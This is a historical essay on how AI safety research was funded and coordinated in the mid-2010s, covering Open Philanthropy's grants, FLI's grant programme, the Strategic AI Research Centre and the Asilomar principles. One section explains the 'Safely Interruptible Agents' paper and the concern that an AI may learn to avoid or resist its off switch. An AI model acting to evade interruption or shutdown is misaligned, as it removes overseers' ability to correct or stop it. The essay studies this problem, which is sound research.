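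Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Tuna and Moskovitz still provide most of its money.

### The trouble with a few donors

Donors can shape research by choosing which approaches to fund, even if they never tell scientists what to conclude. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave far more to CHAI than to MIRI, largely because its staff and advisers found Stuart Russell's approach more promising. They may well have been right, but students choosing between the two kinds of research could see where the jobs would be. If Open Philanthropy was wrong, few other donors could afford to keep MIRI's approach going.

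Having more donors makes a good project less likely to go unfunded. Suppose each donor has a 30% chance of rejecting a project that deserves money. A project with one potential donor would go unfunded 30% of the time, but five donors judging independently would all reject it only about once in 400 times. The donors of the mid-2010s often knew each other and consulted the same few experts, so their judgments weren't independent, and a second or third donor helped less than this calculation suggests. More donors would also give a bad project more chances to find a backer. This is the unilateralist's curse that Nick Bostrom and his colleagues described, applied to funders instead of laboratories.

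Depending on a large funder also takes up staff time. MIRI's senior staff spent several times as much effort on Open Philanthropy's 2016 review as charities usually spend when GiveWell pays them to take part in an evaluation. Open Philanthropy expected to ask for substantially more of their time as it did more work on AI. An organisation with dozens of medium-sized donors might have to please more people, but no single donor could easily ask for so much of its time.

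The money could also stop all at once. Farquhar noticed that the academic grants supporting both FHI and FLI's grantees would end in 2018, and warned of a possible "funding cliff". Researchers who expect to lose their funding may avoid slow, difficult problems or take jobs at companies. FLI had just announced a second round of grants, which could fill part of the gap, but this meant relying on the same intermediary again.

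Donors and charities knew about these problems. Open Philanthropy wanted its 2017 grant to cover only about half of MIRI's budget, and the grant made up at most about 26% of what MIRI raised that year. MIRI received $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy in October, $1.01 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum from another donor in May, and about $2.5 million from 358 donors in its year-end fundraiser. But one donor, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, gave $763,970 of the fundraiser's total. Cryptocurrency prices had risen enormously in 2017, and MIRI could not count on that happening every year.

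The main defence of this arrangement is that hardly anyone else would have paid. Open Philanthropy's August 2015 survey of the field listed Musk as the only funder, according to the overview on GiveWell's website. FLI had received requests for nearly $100 million and could meet only about 7% of them. Coefficient Giving (2025) gives a general explanation for the shortage, which is that competition gives companies a reason to spend too little on safety. A company that builds a more capable system profits immediately, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall mostly on other people. Non-profit funders therefore have to make up the difference.

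This argument is sound within its limits, but Open Philanthropy made it while appealing for new donors. It also claimed to have "jumpstarted" the field from 2015, which overstates its role. MIRI and FHI had already been working for years, and Open Philanthropy's first large contribution added to a competition that Musk was already funding.

Open Philanthropy's contribution was enough to fund every proposal that FLI's panel placed among the strongest, so excellent proposals were scarcer than money in that round. The $100 million in requests therefore also doesn't prove that good research was going unfunded. Some kinds of work had other funders. The Leverhulme Trust gave Cambridge £10 million for CFI, more than twice what Farquhar thought the whole field spent in 2015, and companies paid their own researchers. But CFI had a broad subject and well-known professors. A traditional research council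 seems much less likely to have paid MIRI to study how an ideal reasoner should bet on the digits of pi, and a few unusual donors were probably the only possible funders for work like that.

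## How did the organisations coordinate?

AI safety organisations in the mid-2010s coordinated informally, mostly through people who were involved in several of them. No central body directed or divided up the research, and a group faced few consequences for ignoring the others. The organisations also shared a research centre, wrote papers together and met at conferences. The most important was at Asilomar in California in January 2017, where participants agreed on 23 principles for developing AI. These ties spread ideas quickly and with little effort, but they placed no obligations on any laboratory.

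### The same people

The table gives the main roles of six people who connected the groups.

| Person | Founded or led | Other ties |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | CSER and FLI (co-founder of both) | Donor to MIRI, early investor in DeepMind |
| Nick Bostrom | FHI, Strategic AI Research Centre | Led CFI's Oxford branch |
| Stuart Russell | CHAI | Led CFI's Berkeley branch, held an FLI grant |
| Max Tegmark | FLI (co-founder and president) | Drafted the 2015 open letter with Russell and FHI's Daniel Dewey |
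| Elon Musk | OpenAI (co-chair) | Adviser to CSER, main donor to FLI's grants |
| Paul Christiano | None of these groups | Worked at OpenAI, collaborated with MIRI, advised Open Philanthropy, held an FLI grant |

Less famous researchers also held posts at more than one organisation. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists the speakers at Asilomar with their employers, and several have two. Viktoriya Krakovna appears under DeepMind and FLI, and Andrew Critch under CHAI and MIRI. Jan Leike appears under FHI and DeepMind because he kept a research associate post at FHI when he moved to DeepMind.

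In 2016, researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and DeepMind met every week and held a monthly seminar that alternated between Oxford and London. At one seminar, Owain Evans of FHI led a discussion of the Berkeley paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which had come out months earlier. That May and June, FHI and MIRI ran a 22-day series of talks and workshops in Berkeley, attended by more than fifty people from 25 institutions.

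Coordination made agreement among these organisations weaker evidence than it looked. FLI, FHI and CSER all welcomed the 2015 open letter, but their endorsements were less independent than an outsider might have assumed. FLI's president and an FHI researcher had helped to write the letter, and CSER had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference that came just before it. When CSER (2015) announced Musk's $10 million gift to FLI, it noted that Musk was an adviser to CSER and that CSER's co-founder Tallinn had paid for the conference.

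### The Strategic AI Research Centre

Some of Musk's money soon came back to CSER. In July 2015 FLI awarded the largest grant of its programme, $1.5 million, to a centre that FHI would run with CSER. The grant was about a fifth of the round's total, and FHI expected it to create the world's largest group working on policy and technical responses to smarter-than-human AI.

Tallinn had co-founded both the organisation that gave the money and one of the two that received it, and Musk was the main donor and an adviser to a recipient. These ties created the appearance of a conflict of interest, which a larger field could have avoided. The choice is still easy to defend, because a panel of experts made it and very few other groups were working on long-term AI strategy.

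Bostrom directed the new centre. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces the summary of his proposal, which promised policies that governments, industry leaders and others could adopt. The centre would focus on AI that exceeds human ability in most areas. The proposal argued that governments had often regulated powerful technologies, such as nuclear fission, only after they existed. That could be too late for superintelligence, since safety strategies might take decades to carry out.

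The centre's first papers included Bostrom's on openness and Toby Ord's study of the atomic bomb project. FHI and CSER held a four-day workshop on responsible AI policy, where participants tried to classify the risks and discussed international governance and surveillance. Miles Brundage built a mathematical model of openness between competing laboratories. He also helped organise an Oxford-Cambridge workshop, planned for February 2017, on how criminals and other bad actors might use AI. People from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had agreed to come. The workshop led to a widely read report on the malicious use of AI a year later, with authors from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere.

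These were useful results, but the centre had promised policies. In an addition to Kumar's profile from about 2018, Jade Leung, a researcher in the governance programme that had grown out of the centre, said the team still had no near-term recommendations that were robust and concrete enough, because there was too much uncertainty and much of the work was still finding the right questions. She was candid, and confident bad advice could have done real harm, but three years after the grant the centre still had no firm policy advice on superintelligence to give a government. Its most lasting contribution was probably the governance programme, which Bostrom and Allan Dafoe directed and which became part of what is now GovAI. One of the programme's first major publications, in March 2018, was a study of China's national AI strategy.

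### A paper that four organisations could claim

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, is the clearest example of joint research. It gives DeepMind as Orseau's employer and both FHI and MIRI as Armstrong's. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) introduced Armstrong as a MIRI research associate. FHI presented the paper as a product of its collaboration with DeepMind, and Kumar lists it among the publications of the Strategic AI Research Centre. These descriptions were all legitimate, but adding up the organisations' lists of achievements would count the same paper several times.

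The idea behind "Safely Interruptible Agents" had moved between groups with Armstrong. He had earlier suggested giving a machine compensatory rewards so that it would lose nothing if someone interrupted it, and he and colleagues at MIRI used this idea in their paper on corrigibility. He and Orseau then took a different approach, which they applied to learning methods that engineers used.

Orseau and Armstrong gave the example of a warehouse robot that learns to stay indoors because its owners keep carrying it in from the rain. They wanted a robot that accepts interruptions but learns nothing from them, so they treated the interruption as part of the robot instead of part of its surroundings. When somebody presses the button, an override temporarily controls the robot's actions, and the learning program treats those actions as the robot's own choices. The robot is safely interruptible if it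 eventually makes the choices that would be best if it were never interrupted again. To meet this condition, the learning method Sarsa has to ignore the action the override forced and learn from the one the robot would have picked itself.

A robot that obeys every press of the stop button may never discover what happens beyond the point where people tend to stop it, and so may never learn the task properly. The proof therefore requires the robot to ignore some presses while it is learning, and fewer as time goes on. On one schedule the paper allows, the robot ignores one press in ten after it has been in a situation 100 times, and one in a hundred after 10,000 times. Designers can choose lower rates, but not zero, so the person holding the button cannot be sure that every press will work while the robot is learning.

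Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker result for an idealised agent that could learn to act well in any predictable world a computer can simulate, though no real computer could run the agent. They offered this as a counterexample to the worry, discussed by Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent may resist being shut down. The result shows that resistance isn't inevitable, but it relies on the override lying outside everything the agent reasons about. A real machine that could inspect and edit its own software could reason about the override. Orseau and Armstrong also assumed that the designers had already given the agent the right reward.

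The definition is narrow, and one problem they left open is how a robot should handle scheduled shutdowns. If the owners switch it off at 2 a.m. every night, it ought to finish or pack up its work beforehand, but a robot that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it would start a delicate job at 1.55.

More than a hundred press articles mentioned the paper. It dealt with how to stop a machine from learning to avoid its off switch, which is harder than installing one. Some newspapers missed this point and described the paper as Google's "big red button".

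### Asilomar, January 2017

FLI held its second big conference at Asilomar from 5 to 8 January 2017, after a two-day workshop for its grant winners. More than 100 people came. Biologists had met at the same place in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering. The sponsors of the 2017 conference were Musk, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, a research centre called the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines, and Alexander Tamas, an investor who also supported AI safety research at FHI.

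The guests were more varied than the sponsors. Bostrom, Tallinn and Shane Legg gave the talks on superintelligence, but Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who doubted that superintelligence was an urgent problem, spoke on panels. Kate Crawford, who had called worries about existential risk a distraction seven months earlier, discussed law with OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google's Kent Walker. Her AI Now co-founder, Meredith Whittaker, also attended. The American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch each had a speaker. All three founders of CSER took part (CSER, 2017), as did people from CFI and FHI.

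The organisers of the Asilomar conference wanted to find out whether AI researchers had any shared vision of the technology. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they first collected opinions from published reports on AI and condensed them into a list of principles. They asked the guests for comments before the conference and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, wrote some new ones and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. Finally, the organisers polled all the participants on every version and kept a principle only if at least 90% of them supported it.

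That is a demanding test, but it applied to each principle separately. If a tenth of the participants had opposed each one, the average participant would have objected to 2.3 of the 23, and nobody might have accepted the whole list. The real agreement was probably much higher. The rule also favoured uncontroversial statements, since any 11 people in a group of 100 could block a principle.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has five principles on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. Some apply to software already in use, such as COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used in US courts. Under one principle, an automated system involved in a court's decision should give an explanation that a competent person can check. Others call for "strict safety and control measures" on AI that improves or copies itself, and for planning against existential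 risks in proportion to their expected impact.

Principle 5, on race avoidance, reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It does not define those standards. Under principle 23, people should develop superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", and for all humanity rather than one state or organisation. This leaves open who decides which ideals are widely shared, and whether anyone should build a superintelligence at all, although by 2025 FLI was calling for a ban.

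The signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google and Tom Gruber of Apple, as well as Musk, Russell, Stephen Hawking and Yoshua Bengio. LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky also signed, though they disagreed about most other things. By June 2023 the list had 5,720 names, including 1,797 AI and robotics researchers.

### Vague, unenforceable and written by guests

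Within weeks, Gizmodo Australia objected that developers could break any of the principles without consequences and that nobody was responsible for enforcing or updating them. It also objected that some were extremely vague, such as the goal of creating "beneficial intelligence".

Anthony Aguirre of FLI replied that vagueness was a strength at such an early stage. He hoped people would interpret the goal in many ways, as long as developers thought about the effects of their tools as well as their speed and power. This is a fair defence of a text meant to start a conversation, but it is less convincing when people later cite the text as evidence of consensus.

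Two signatories' comments on principle 19 show why. The principle says that, since there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on what AI will be able to do. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the literal statement. But it bothered him because he thought it hinted that superhuman AI might arrive very soon, and he was much more worried about lost jobs and about terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville thought researchers should assume that AI would become as capable as possible and prepare for that, a much stronger conclusion than the principle's wording supports.

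The philosopher Patrick Lin, who had been at Asilomar, argued that norms can work without legal penalties. He said the United States had never signed the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but followed it anyway, because breaking such a strong norm would be politically damaging. But in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. A government may follow a norm for years and then break it when it believes it has a good enough reason, and a leading AI laboratory would be most tempted to cut corners in the same situation.

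Another fair objection is that FLI chose the people who wrote the rules. Most of the speakers worked at American or British institutions, and Baidu, represented by Ng, was the only Chinese organisation on the programme. Aguirre said FLI wanted to involve many kinds of people but to base the process on the knowledge of those who build AI. FLI also let anyone sign afterwards and published discussions of individual principles, but later signatories could not change the wording agreed in January.

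Lin made the more basic complaint that people at Asilomar talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but very little about what those values were.

### Would anyone stop racing?

Several researchers discussed principle 5 in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017). Susan Craw, a professor of AI, thought it would be hard to police unless people accepted it. The philosopher Susan Schneider expected trouble from countries and companies with an interest in secrecy. Musk, who had signed the principles, said that companies more or less had to race, because a competitor that raced alone would crush them.

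The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene thought that racing at the expense of safety was selfish, and made sense only for people who expected to get most of the benefit themselves. That describes some companies, but a founder who sincerely believes that a less careful rival will otherwise win can compromise on safety without feeling guilty. OpenAI's founders had talked about Google roughly as such a rival.

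Toby Ord was more hopeful in an early paper for the Strategic AI Research Centre, suggesting that rational competitors may have strong reasons to avoid a reckless race. For example, suppose that two equally matched laboratories each value finishing first at 10 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at −100. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 5. If one cuts corners, its chance of winning rises to 90%, worth 9, but it also creates a 10% risk of disaster, an expected loss of 10. Its expected payoff falls to −1, so it does better to be careful, even without a treaty. But if its managers believe the risk is only 1%, they expect 9 − 1 = 8 and cut corners.

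The laboratories would therefore have needed to agree about the size of the danger, but the principles did not require that. People could sign them whether they thought the risk was tiny or enormous.

### California and after

On 30 August 2018 the California legislature unanimously passed a resolution supporting the Asilomar AI Principles. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called this historic, but acknowledged that the principles created no enforceable policies or regulations. The resolution was not legally binding either.

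In 2023 a member of the state assembly introduced a resolution nearly identical to the earlier one. According to CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), the Assembly passed it 74 to 0 on 14 August. Nine days later the Senate sent it to a committee, where it died. No organisation had registered support or opposition for the committee hearing in July, when FLI was campaigning for a pause in training the largest models.

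The official analysis for that hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023), illustrates how people read such a list. The analyst wrote that the principles put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, although none of the 23 mentions profits. She also wrote that the resolution did not specifically address the threat of extinction that AI executives had warned about that May, but Principle 21, which she had reprinted in full, refers to "catastrophic or existential risks". That a careful reader could miss this suggests the principles did little to explain the danger to lawmakers.

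*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which FLI helped to organise in March 2026, repeats most of principle 16 from 2017: "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems." It is far stricter than principle 23 on superintelligence, and repeats FLI's 2025 call for a prohibition. By 2026 FLI wanted someone to check on developers, whereas in 2017 it had asked them to have good intentions.

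### Working across the divide

The Asilomar conference was about AI's distant future, but it included critics of present-day AI. Eight months later, The Future Society (TFS) opened a civic debate that was mostly about AI's nearer effects, but FLI, CSER and CFI were partners. FHI had already been in contact with TFS in 2016. Kay Firth-Butterfield of IEEE, who helped to open the debate, had been on the ethics panel at Asilomar. Her view that AI would bring profound change before it became "advanced" suited both events.

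The two groups both wanted the benefits of AI to be widely shared, and they worried about autonomous weapons and competition that lowered standards. But only the Asilomar principles called for controls on self-improving machines, even though three of TFS's partners had been founded partly or wholly to think about such systems.

A list of partners is poor evidence of how much each one did. CSER may have sent experts to the discussions or may only have told its mailing list about them. Either way, the partnership probably helped TFS find participants and gave the debate some credibility with people who worried about the long term.

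### What nobody was responsible for

Sebastian Farquhar, who had been at Asilomar, discussed coordination a few weeks later in the survey of funding that AI Impacts republished. He warned that slow growth in non-technical work could in the future leave gaps in communication among the safety teams and between them and other AI researchers. In early 2017 the teams were still talking to each other a good deal; FHI and DeepMind, for example, met weekly.

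The organisations could coordinate informally because there were so few of them. Four technical teams, such as those at MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain, form only six pairs, which a few friendships can cover. The 50 or so organisations that Farquhar thought had safety programmes form about 1,200. He thought merging the technical work into a handful of large teams might make dialogue easier. But it could also weaken the incentive to talk, because researchers with plenty of good colleagues in their own office have less need of colleagues in other cities.

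The connection with the rest of the AI profession was weaker. About a hundred prominent people heard the arguments at a conference held every two years, but many of them then returned to their usual research. Some signed a list of principles, but that did not give students supervisors who worked on safety. Farquhar wanted more senior academics to take up problems like those in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", because students tend to work on what their supervisors work on.

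The most serious gap was between companies. Under principle 5, teams were to avoid cutting corners on safety standards, but nobody wrote those standards or had the right to inspect a laboratory. Conn asked her readers how teams could get outside feedback on their precautions without giving away trade secrets. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had made recommendations that the US National Institutes of Health turned into rules the following year for the research it funded. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants. Technology companies paid for their own AI research, so no funder could enforce rules on them in this way.

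In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to help a careful rival that was close to building AGI. This was the closest any organisation came to a real commitment, but no other laboratory was party to it, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough.
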